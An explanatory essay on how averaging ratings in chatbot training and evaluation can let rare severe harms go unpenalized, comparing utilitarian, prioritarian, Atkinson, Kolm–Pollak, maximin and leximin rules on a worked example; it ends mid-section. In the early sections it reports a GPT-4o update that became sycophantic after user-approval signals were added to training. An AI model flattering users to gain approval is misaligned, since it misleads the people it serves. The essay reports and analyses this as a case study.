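# How averaged scores let rare severe harms go unpenalized, and what other aggregation rules do

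## How harms to many people become one score

An aggregation rule turns the outcomes of many people, or of many cases, into one score. The most familiar rule is the average, which is the sum of the outcomes divided by their number. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on averages because a popular chatbot has far more conversations than anyone can read, and they must still decide whether a new version is better than the old one. But an average can rise while a few people's outcomes become terrible, if enough others gain a little. Researchers in welfare economics, which studies how to compare states of society, and in the theory of financial risk studied this problem long before chatbots existed and developed alternatives. Some of their rules give extra weight to people who are badly off, and others count only the worst cases.

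### From a reply to a number

Each outcome first gets its own rating. A user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, a paid rater gives an answer four out of five, or a second program labels a reply safe or unsafe. The developer then averages these ratings over prompts, conversations or users, and uses the average as a training target or to choose which version to launch.

The standard way to train on such marks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paying people to judge every answer in a training run would be too expensive, so people rate or compare a limited number of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their ratings. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This raises the average reward over the training prompts. If one kind of prompt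 makes up one in ten thousand of them, it has a weight of one in ten thousand in that average, however much is at stake for the person who would type it. The developer can increase that weight by adding more prompts of that kind.

Developers usually use more than one reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several signals that the company weighs against each other, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The developer therefore merges different criteria into one number before averaging over people. In an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as another signal. The company later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

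To choose between finished versions, companies run A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version, the others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. OpenAI judges these tests by "aggregate metrics" such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Before the A/B tests, it also runs fixed sets of test prompts, hands-on trials by staff, and safety evaluations that can block a launch. For the GPT-4o update, the test prompts gave good results and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The company's account doesn't say how many people came to serious harm, so the case doesn't measure small gains for many against severe harm to a few, but it does show a company giving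 more weight to averages over users than to a warning with no number attached. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such warnings even when the A/B tests look good.

### Two versions and a million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, each with a well-being of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and its developer is choosing between two updates.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
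| Most users | 1,000,000 at 50.5 | 999,900 at 51 |
| Harmed users | none | 100 at 1 |
| Average | 50.5 | 50.995 |

Version B has the higher average, by almost half a point. Three quantities explain why. Let p be the share of people whom B severely harms (0.0001), L the distance by which they fall below the majority (50 points), and g the majority's gain over version A (0.5 points). B's average is the majority's level minus pL. A's average is the majority's level minus g. Hence

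average of B − average of A = (51 − pL) − (51 − g) = g − pL = 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495.

B has the higher average, despite the harm, whenever pL is less than g. In this example, pL is far below g, because the hundred ruined users lower version B's average by only 0.005 points. B would stay ahead until 10,000 people, one in a hundred, had dropped to 1. Making the harm more severe would barely change the average, because the scale ends at 0 and nobody can fall more than 51 points below the majority. With a hundred victims, pL therefore cannot exceed 0.0051. B's average would still be higher if everyone scored 50.99 under version A.

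Each point the hundred lose counts as much in the average as a point anyone else loses, so a person who thinks that well-being should simply be added up has no reason to object to the result. The hundred have little effect on the average because they are a very small share of the people counted. A share that small may still be many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time of that update at 500 million people a week, and one in ten thousand of those is 50,000 people.

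### Four places where a severe harm can vanish

The condition assumes that p and L enter the average undistorted, but often they do not. A severe harm can disappear because of the scale used to score it, the unit the developer counts, or the averaging itself, or because the case never enters the data.

A pass/fail scale ignores severity, so a reply that contributes to a death and a reply that is merely rude each count as one failure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. They found that 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

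The leading companies' reports use the same kind of scale. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within company policy. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate" over 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the drop came from questions about illegal substances, where many of the failing replies discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly to catch more kinds of failure, which is sensible, but a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the extra failures were this mild or far worse.

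Voting takes even less account of severity. Suppose the developer asks each of the million users which version they prefer, and each gets one vote. The 999,900 choose B to gain half a point, and the hundred choose A to avoid ruin. B wins whenever p is below one half, however large the loss L and however small the gain g. A pass/fail test for "no worse off than before" would favor A, by 100% to 99.99%, but it would give the same two figures if the hundred had only slipped from 50 to 49.

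Yu and colleagues recommend that test designers borrow from safety engineering and score risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. This fixes the scale but still averages the harm, because severity times likelihood is pL again. For version B, the result is 0.005 points per user, the same number that g exceeded before.

The value of p depends on whether we count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicidal planning or intent, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, although the message count also included implicit signs and the user count did not. The chatbot had not necessarily harmed any of these people, so the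 percentages are not values of p, but the same phenomenon looks three to seven times rarer in messages than in people. The difference could be much larger in the running example. If every user sends a hundred messages and each of the hundred victims is ruined by a single message, one message in a million is harmful.

Single replies can look fine even when the whole conversation does not. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found 99.30% of Fable 5.1's single replies harmless, again without a system prompt, but the model behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of simulated conversations, give or take 14 points. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, the two figures were 100% and 94%. The gap between 99.30% and 60% arises partly because one bad reply spoils a conversation, but that cannot explain most of it. If each reply independently had a 99.30% chance of being harmless,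 a conversation of twenty replies would be harmless throughout about 87% of the time, and it would take more than seventy replies to bring that down to 60%. The rest presumably comes from a different grading scheme and from the simulated users, whom Anthropic's experts design to be difficult over many turns. Even a whole conversation may be too small a unit to judge. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until someone reads it together with signs of distress from a separate, earlier conversation.

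Even with a fine-grained scale and the right unit, averaging can hide the harm when pL < g, and a reader who sees only the average cannot recover the individual scores. In the same 2026 post, OpenAI reports that the short safety notes ChatGPT keeps about earlier conversations scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. If that scale starts at 1, nearly all the notes could be decent, or five out of six could be perfect and one in six worthless.

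Finally, a test may never include the harmful case. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 test sets as covering only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and only two as able to reveal entirely unforeseen ones. An A/B test can in principle reveal anything that users run into, but ten trials with 1,000 users each would include, on average, only one of version B's victims, so a single trial can miss them by chance.

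Developers respond by collecting hard cases. OpenAI built its tests for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests measure how often the model fails in dangerous situations, but not how often those situations arise, which is also needed to calculate p. Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with estimates of real-world frequency and found that the estimated risk from systems with similar test scores can differ tenfold.

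Estimating the frequency is hard. OpenAI compares the search for rare conversations to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. One in 10,000 is also the value of p in the running example. A detector that caught 99 of the hundred victims and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 9,999 false alarms alongside the 99 correct detections.

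### What a harm is measured against

L is the distance between the hundred and the majority. That works for the arithmetic but not as a definition of harm. Version A's users are also half a point below version B's majority, but few people would say that A harms them, because they only miss a benefit.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) draws this line with a default level of well-being. Under its definition, an event harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse than an alternative outcome and below the default. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect any, so the default is to have none and Batman doesn't harm him. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, the default plausibly includes the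 clubs, so Batman harms him by keeping them.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines a numerical measure of harm. The amount of harm is the default well-being or the well-being that the alternative would have brought, whichever is lower, minus the person's actual well-being. If the result is negative, or if the action did not cause the outcome, the harm is zero.

For the two chatbot versions, the natural default is 50, where everyone started. Version A then harms nobody, while version B harms each of the hundred by 49 points, or 4,900 points in total. A developer who wants to minimize total harm therefore picks A, although the average favors B. But if users have come to regard 51 as normal, perhaps because a rival product already provides it, A harms 999,900 people by half a point each, or 499,950 points in total, while B's total is only 4,950. Minimizing harm now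 favors B, because the benefits people miss under A count as harms and outweigh the harm to the hundred. This happens whenever the default is above about 50.505. Beckers and colleagues regard simply adding up harms as inadequate, and among other remedies they propose a penalty for policies whose harm falls disproportionately on particular groups.

The measured harm therefore depends heavily on the default, which the definition does not specify. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a medication that keeps her stable, at a well-being of 0.5, or have an operation that cures her completely but carries a small risk of death. If full health is the default, the operation has the lower expected harm. If she has grown used to the medication and 0.5 is the default, staying on it does not harm her, and only the operation can. They also allow the default to be a range instead of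 a point, so that a change within the range is neither a harm nor a benefit.

Beckers and colleagues reject defining harm relative to a default action. Under an earlier definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson, harm is a loss compared with what some default action would have brought about, so whoever takes the default action harms no one. Beckers and colleagues object with a case of rare, severe harm, the kind that an average hides. A doctor prescribes a medication that sets off a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If following clinical guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done no harm under this definition, which is hard to believe.

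People can disagree about the default in good faith. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an automated system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumor and the patient dies. The family compares this death with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other possible outcomes under that policy.

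## Adding up well-being: utilitarian and prioritarian rules

The family and the hospital disagree about what to compare the patient's death with. A utilitarian doesn't have to settle that dispute, because a lost point of well-being counts equally whether we call it a harm or a missed benefit. The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by total well-being, or by the average, which gives the same ranking if the number of people stays the same. Version B ranks first under this rule. The prioritarian rule also adds up well-being, but it gives a point more weight the worse off its recipient is. This can reverse the ranking, though only if the extra weight is much heavier than economists often choose.

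### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Early utilitarians more or less took the sum for granted. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no argument for it in Jeremy Bentham, who told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he derived a weighted sum from assumptions that do not mention adding.

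The assumptions are about lotteries, which in economics means any list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out three:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. For anyone with such preferences, there is a set of numbers for the outcomes, called utilities, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average.
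- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms. In the running example, "society" is the developer, who chooses on behalf of the users.
- Society respects unanimity, which economists call the Pareto condition. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If at least one person prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

Society's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights a and a constant b:

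W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The argument starts from the Pareto condition, which requires society to give the same score to any two options that give everybody the same utility. Society's score can therefore depend only on the list of individual utilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between two options. Under expected utility theory, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the two options, and society's score for the toss is halfway between its two scores. The same reasoning works for any other odds. The function that turns the list of utilities into society's score must therefore turn halfway points into halfway points, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. The weights are positive because society must prefer an option if someone prefers it and nobody else objects.

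A curved function fails this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a coin toss that leaves Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, or the other way round, so that each has an expected well-being of 50. Suppose society added up the square roots of well-being. Either result would then be exactly as good as one in which both have 45, because √80 + √20 = 2√45, and society would prefer a guaranteed 46 each to the toss. If Carlie and Dave judge lotteries by their expected well-being, both prefer the toss, so society goes against a unanimous preference. (Some prioritarians take the square root of each person's expected well-being instead, which respects unanimity but gives up expected utility theory for society.)

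The theorem allows unequal weights. The developer could count each of the hundred victims 102 times and everyone else once, and version A would then win. If utilities are on a common scale, the weights can be made equal by adding a further assumption, anonymity, which says that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes no difference. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who must judge a society without knowing which of its members she is. If she gives herself an equal chance of being each of them and follows expected utility theory, she ranks societies by average utility. To her, version B offers a 99.99% chance of 51 and a 0.01% chance of 1, while version A offers a certain 50.5. The philosopher John Rawls objected to her using probabilities at all, since she has no evidence to base them on.

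Equal weights also mean little unless we can compare different people's utilities. Doubling someone's weight has the same effect as doubling her utility numbers, and her choices among lotteries fit both sets of numbers equally well. Mononen shows in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this problem often disappears once society departs from expected utility theory. For example, society's choices reveal how it compares people if it ranks options by a mixture of the average and the lowest utility, but not if it ranks them by the sum alone.

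The theorem also needs everyone to agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, the assumptions contradict each other. A sum in which each person's utilities are multiplied by her own probabilities cannot in general be rewritten as one social utility multiplied by one set of probabilities. This restriction matters for a chatbot because a developer with reassuring test results and a user who has read about rare disasters may well disagree about p.

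A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI acting for all of humanity should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that unless the AI maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, it may choose something that everyone likes less than an alternative. One commenter objects with an example in which two agents fight over the universe, one to fill it with paperclips and the other with staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off in expectation cannot hand the universe to either, but it can toss a coin. It would then prefer the toss to either result, which expected utility theory forbids. So the second assumption, which looks like only a consistency requirement, can conflict with a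 guarantee that nobody is made worse off in expectation.

### How severe is ruin?

A utilitarian can accept the theorem and still dislike version B. The average does take severity into account. With one victim in 10,000, version A would win if L exceeded 5,000 points, but a scale from 0 to 100 cannot represent a loss that large. Whoever set L at 50 and g at 0.5 decided that ruin is exactly 100 times as bad as missing the small improvement. If that ratio is wrong, the remedy is to correct the severity scale, not the aggregation rule.

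We can use expected utility theory to check the scale by asking a user whether she would accept a small risk of ending up like one of the hundred in return for the half-point improvement. On the current scores, she should accept any risk below 1%. If she and all the other users would refuse even a risk of one in 10,000, then L is more than 5,000 on a scale built from their choices. If we keep the majority at 51, the hundred are below −4,949, and version A has the higher average. But the users might accept such a risk, since people often run small risks of death for minor conveniences. The utilitarian would then still favor version B, and would have better evidence for it than before.

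The economist Amartya Sen and, after him, John Weymark doubted that such a scale measures well-being. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the doubt with someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. Her utilities must satisfy

U(1,000) − U(500) > U(500) − U(0).

The inequality only restates her choice of the gamble, and she may enjoy risk, so it doesn't show that the second $500 would do her more good than the first. Other numbers that put her lotteries in the same order, such as the cubes of the expected utilities, also represent her preferences, and the inequality may fail for them. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, summarizes the objection that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, meaning that it fixes only an order, while utilitarian conclusions need a cardinal measure, one on which the sizes of differences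 mean something. Harsanyi may therefore have proved that society should add up certain numbers without proving that it should add up well-being.

Greaves replies that the ordinary meaning of "well-being" included no exact scale before decision theory provided one. People could say that one life was better than another, but their usage did not settle whether the gap between two lives was twice or three times the gap between two others. If so, Harsanyi was free to fix the scale by choices under risk, and the dispute is mostly about words. Mongin and Pivato take the middle position that the critics have shown these utilities might fail to measure well-being, but would need a separate argument to show that they do fail.

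The objection matters in practice for developers, even if Greaves is right. Harsanyi's theorem supports averaging numbers that already reflect how much people would risk to avoid each outcome. Thumbs-up clicks and ratings out of five don't come from choices among lotteries, so the theorem doesn't support averaging them.

Opponents of the theorem can also use the gap between utility and well-being. Suppose we have an independent measure of well-being, and people's choices under risk follow its square root. Adding up their utilities, as Harsanyi recommends, then means adding up square roots of well-being, which is a prioritarian rule. The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether utilitarianism and prioritarianism really differ, because any prioritarian ranking becomes utilitarian once we relabel the transformed numbers "well-being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that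 a measure of well-being must be plausible in its own right and shouldn't be constructed to fit a preferred moral ranking. On this view, someone who thinks version B is worse must still say whether the scores understate the harm to the hundred, or whether the scores are right and a loss to people so badly off matters more.

### Giving more weight to the worse off

Prioritarians take the second option. The philosopher Derek Parfit made their view prominent in a 1991 lecture, where he stated that "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." He borrowed a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent can move to the city, where a sick child can get treatment, or to the suburbs, where a healthy child would flourish. Parfit set the healthy child's well-being at 20 and the sick child's at 10 in the city, compared with 25 and 9 in the suburbs. The suburbs have the higher total,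 34 against 30, but many people would choose the city.

Parfit distinguished giving priority to the worse off from a concern for equality. He pointed out that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian gives weight to the sick child because of how badly off that child is, however well off the other child is. In the running example, a victim's loss would matter just as much whether the other users were at 51 or at 90.

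The formal version of the view replaces each person's well-being w with f(w) before adding:

prioritarian score = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* uses this definition to evaluate government policies. The function f must be strictly increasing, so that a gain to anyone always counts, and strictly concave, so that equal gains count for less as well-being rises. The square root is a simple example.

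Concavity guarantees the Pigou–Dalton condition, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this condition, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. Suppose that under version B we could take 10 points from a user at 51 and give them to a victim at 1, leaving them at 41 and 11. A utilitarian would be indifferent, but the sum of the square roots would rise from 8.14 to 9.72. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the condition that separates prioritarians from utilitarians.

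The condition does not settle the choice between versions A and B, however, because changing from A to B is not an equal transfer. The hundred would lose 49.5 points each, or 4,950 in total, while everyone else would gain half a point, or 499,950 in total. A ranks higher only if a lost point counts on average more than 101 times as much as a gained one, which depends on how sharply f curves.

### Working the example

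The most widely used functions belong to a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, who wrote about the measurement of income inequality in 1970. One parameter, γ (gamma), sets the degree of priority:

f(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or f(w) = log w when γ = 1

At γ = 0 the rule is utilitarian. At γ = 0.5 it adds square roots (doubled, which doesn't change how it ranks outcomes), at γ = 1 it adds logarithms, and at γ = 2 it adds −1/w. A small gain to someone at half your level counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to you.

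Sums of square roots or reciprocals are hard to interpret, so economists often convert them back into a level of well-being. The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the level that, if everybody had it, would be exactly as good as that outcome under the rule in question. For version A it is 50.5 under every rule, because everybody is already at that level. Version B is better under a given rule if its equivalent is higher.

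With square roots, version B's average is 0.9999 × √51 + 0.0001 × √1 = 7.1408. Squaring that gives an equivalent of 50.991, so B wins easily. With natural logarithms, the average is 0.9999 × log 51 + 0.0001 × log 1 = 3.9314, and the equivalent is 50.980. At γ = 2, the average of 1/w is 0.9999/51 + 0.0001/1 = 0.019706, and its reciprocal is 50.746, so B still wins.

| Rule | Equivalent of version B | Victims needed for A to win | Choice |
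|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (γ = 0) | 50.995 | more than 10,000 | B |
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 50.991 | about 5,700 | B |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 50.980 | about 2,500 | B |
| γ = 2 | 50.746 | about 200 | B |
| γ = 3 | 45.43 | 8 | A |

To find the point where the verdict changes, set the two scores equal:

50.5^(1−γ) = 0.9999 × 51^(1−γ) + 0.0001 × 1^(1−γ)

At γ = 1 both sides equal 1 whatever the well-being levels are, so that solution is trivial. The only other solution is γ ≈ 2.22, which makes a small gain for someone at 1 count about 6,200 times as much as the same gain for someone at 51. This is far more than the required factor of 101 because that factor is an average over the whole fall from 50.5 to 1, and most of the fall happens at levels where the extra weight is modest. With the logarithm, for instance, a point at level 1 counts 51 times as much as a point at level 51, but averaged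 over the whole fall, a lost point counts only about four times as much as a gained one.

Mild priority for the worse off therefore still lets a one-in-10,000 harm be outweighed. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) note in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* that applied studies of inequality frequently use γ values of 0.5 and 1. A developer who replaced the plain average with either of these rules could truthfully say that the new score favored the worse off, but would still launch version B. Even with Parfit's numbers for the two children, the square root (γ = 0.5) and the logarithm (γ = 1) both rank the suburbs higher, and the city ranks higher only when γ exceeds about 1.9.

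### Where zero lies

The threshold of 2.22 depends on where the scale's zero is set, which doesn't affect the difference between plain averages. Suppose the scale began ten points lower, so that everyone's score rose by ten under both versions without any change in their lives. The hundred would then be at 11, and the Atkinson rule would switch to A only at a γ of about 4.3. Subtracting 0.9 points from the original scores instead would put the hundred at 0.1 and lower the threshold to about 1.7. Subtracting a full point would put them at zero, where f is minus infinity for every γ of 1 or more, so every rule with such a γ would choose A even if there were only one victim among a billion users.

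The Atkinson rule compares ratios of well-being. Multiplying everyone's well-being by the same number leaves its ranking unchanged, so the unit of measurement doesn't matter, but adding a constant changes the ratios and can change the ranking. The rule therefore needs a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero, as weight and income do. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, list the choice of such a scale among the distinctive ethical decisions a prioritarian must make.

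Well-being has no obvious zero. One common proposal puts it at a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. Some lives may be worse than that, and Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, shows that the Atkinson rule, which is meant to protect people from ruin, fails for such lives. For many values of γ, the function is undefined below zero, so one person with negative well-being makes the whole sum undefined. For other values, the function is defined there but has the wrong shape. At γ = 3, for example, it falls as negative well-being rises, so the rule would recommend making the most miserable people more miserable.

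Putting zero at the worst possible life would avoid negative numbers, but Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life, because any amount of suffering could be greater. He also considers resetting zero for each decision, at the lowest level that anyone could reach under any of the options. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either raise both by 1 point or raise Bob alone by 3. With zero at their present level, the results are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the square-root rule ranks helping both higher. Now add a third option that would make each of them 100 points worse off. Zero moves down to that level, so the first two results become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule ranks helping Bob alone higher. Adding an option that nobody would choose has reversed the ranking of the other two. Nebel concludes that we should reject the Atkinson rule.

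### An exponential alternative

The Kolm–Pollak rule, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, has no need of a zero. It gives a loss exponentially more weight the deeper it goes. Written as a score for losses, where lower is better, it is

(1/θ) × log(average of e^(θ × loss))

and the parameter θ (theta) sets the degree of priority. When θ is close to zero, the score is close to the average loss. Finance uses the same formula as a measure of risk.

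Take the majority's 51 points under version B as the reference level. Under version A everybody is half a point below it, so A's score is 0.5 whatever θ is. Under version B, 99.99% of users lose nothing and the rest lose 50 points:

score of B = (1/θ) × log(0.9999 + 0.0001 × e^(50θ))

At θ = 0.1, e^(50θ) is about 148 and B's score is 0.146, so B wins. At θ = 0.2, e^(50θ) is about 22,000 and B's score is 5.8, so A wins clearly. The two versions tie at θ ≈ 0.13. B's equally distributed equivalent is 51 minus its score, which is 50.85 at θ = 0.1 and 45.2 at θ = 0.2.

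Adding the same number to everybody's well-being changes none of these comparisons, and the rule also works with negative values. However, the unit now matters. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same users and the same harms would need a θ of 1.3 instead of 0.13. Readers can therefore interpret a published θ only if they know the scale, whereas for γ they need to know what level of well-being counts as zero.

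The exponential rule is also easier to apply to records of harm. In *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, Sheriff and Maguire (2014) compare inequality measures for pollution, where more is worse. They find that the Atkinson index is inappropriate for such data without a transformation, but that the Kolm–Pollak index is convenient for both good and bad outcomes. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* explains that the Atkinson formula, when applied to amounts of harm, gives the most weight to the people who suffer least.

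Measuring a good instead of a harm, such as the chance of survival instead of the chance of death, can make serious differences nearly disappear. Suppose one group of users has a 1% risk of ruin and another has a 0.01% risk. The first risk is a hundred times the second, but the chances of escaping ruin are 99% and 99.99%, so the two groups count as almost equally well off under a rule that uses ratios. Safety reports that give only the percentage of harmless replies also measure the good instead of the harm.

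### Who chooses the weight?

Prioritarianism does not determine γ or θ. Parfit acknowledged that his view does not say how much priority to give the worse off, and that "we must simply use our judgement". If the rule permits launching version B at γ = 2 but blocks it at γ = 3, a critic can fairly complain that the developer may be choosing the parameter to get the answer it wants.

There is less room for judgement than it seems, though, because a view about small differences in well-being can have drastic consequences for large ones. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, start from the modest preference that two people have 50 each rather than one having 49.1 and the other 51, although the second total is 0.1 higher. They prove that a prioritarian who has this preference at every level of well-being must also refuse to let half of a population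 lose 8 points each, however much the other half would gain. The value of a further point has to fall by some fixed proportion with each step up the scale, and these reductions compound until even an unlimited gain has only a limited value.

Limiting the preference to lower levels doesn't help much. In another of Nebel and Stefánsson's examples, a prioritarian refuses to let one person lose 0.75 points so that an equally well-off person can gain 1, but only at levels up to 100. She must still prefer a population in which everyone is at 75 to one in which half are at 55 and the other half at 1.67 million. Nebel and Stefánsson lean towards giving up prioritarianism, but they grant that a committed prioritarian could accept these results or abandon the original preference about small differences.

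The Kolm–Pollak rule has this problem. At θ = 0.13, the lowest value at which it chooses version A, it implies exactly the modest preference that Nebel and Stefánsson describe, at every level of well-being. It therefore forbids one person to lose more than about 5.3 points to benefit one equally well-off person, however much that person would gain. To save the hundred, the developer would have to adopt a rule that rejects many ordinary trade-offs.

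If we can say what level of well-being counts as zero, the Atkinson rule at γ = 2.22 departs less from utilitarian verdicts than the other rule does in everyday cases, where the stakes are small. It would let one person lose up to 0.98% of her well-being so that an equally well-off person could gain 1%, while a utilitarian would allow a loss of just under 1%. When the stakes are large, it too sets an absolute limit, and no gain to the other person can justify taking more than 43% of her well-being.

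The prioritarian's best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that people's judgements can be measured. Researchers usually ask people how much waste they would accept in a transfer from rich to poor. A γ of 3 means that giving one person a dollar is worth taking up to eight dollars from someone twice as rich, if the amounts are small. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite two surveys about income with average values of 2.9 and 3.27. Both averages are above 2.22, but they don't show that most people would choose version A, because a dollar also does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, which is a separate reason to favor the poor.

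The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that γ = 2 sounds extreme when described as approving a small transfer to someone half as well off even though three-quarters of the money is wasted. It sounds moderate when described through a principle that requires γ to be at least 2, namely that a transfer is acceptable if the giver loses the same percentage of her starting income as the recipient gains of his.

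Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose asking instead how far one person's income may fall so that another's can rise without limit. Suppose Ana and Ben start with the same income, and Ben's is the one that rises. Under the Atkinson rule with γ of 1 or less, a large enough gain to Ben would justify taking almost everything Ana has. With γ above 1, she keeps at least a fraction 2^(1/(1−γ)) of her income, which is half at γ = 2 and about 71% at γ = 3. Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect people's answers to imply higher values of γ than their answers to the usual question, because this one draws attention to the person who makes the sacrifice.

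If we ask the same question about well-being, the threshold of 2.22 corresponds to a floor of about 57%. Someone who would let Ana fall to half her level, but no further, has a γ of 2 and still prefers version B. But the question involves only two people, and version B has 9,999 beneficiaries for every victim. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that with two beneficiaries instead of one, Ana's floor at γ = 2 drops from a half to a third. By the same formula, it drops to one ten-thousandth with 9,999 beneficiaries. A person who answered "half" with only Ben in mind may not have meant to agree to that, so a survey about rare chatbot harms would have to state how many people benefit.

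## Putting the worst-off first: maximin, leximin and limits on adding up harms

Under the Atkinson rule, Ana's protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows, though less so when γ is higher. With 9,999 beneficiaries who start at her level, she keeps at least 36% of her well-being at γ = 10 and 91% at γ = 100. As γ grows without limit, that minimum approaches 100%, so in the limit no gain to the others can justify taking anything from her. The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome also approaches the well-being of its worst-off person.

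The maximin rule, short for "maximize the minimum", ranks outcomes by that lowest level. The worst-off users are at 50.5 under version A and at 1 under version B, so maximin ranks A higher, and it would do so even if B harmed only one of a billion users. Only the order of people's levels matters, so the developer doesn't have to choose γ or θ or know where zero lies. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the worst share of cases, and it becomes maximin when that share shrinks to one person.

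But a maximin ranking depends only on the lowest level. Suppose the developer could repair version B for 99 of the hundred victims, leaving one user at 1. Maximin would rank the repaired and unrepaired versions equally, because the lowest level is still 1, although 99 people are far better off and nobody is worse off. Leximin, or "lexical maximin", avoids this tie. It lists everyone's levels from lowest to highest under each version and compares the lists entry by entry until they differ. Here the first entries are both 1, but the second is 51 with the repair and 1 without it, so leximin ranks the repaired version higher.

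### From two people to a million

Leximin follows from a condition about only two people, which economists call Hammond equity after Peter Hammond. Suppose two options differ only for two people, and the same person is worse off under both. If each option is better for a different person, the one that is better for the worse-off person ranks higher. The Pigou–Dalton condition covers only transfers in which one person gains exactly what the other loses. Under Hammond equity, a change that takes 40 points from the better-off person and gives the other only 0.01 still counts as an improvement, as long as the better-off person remains better off.

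d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that leximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond equity and three other conditions. One is anonymity and another is a strong form of the Pareto condition. The third is independence, which says that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities under those two.

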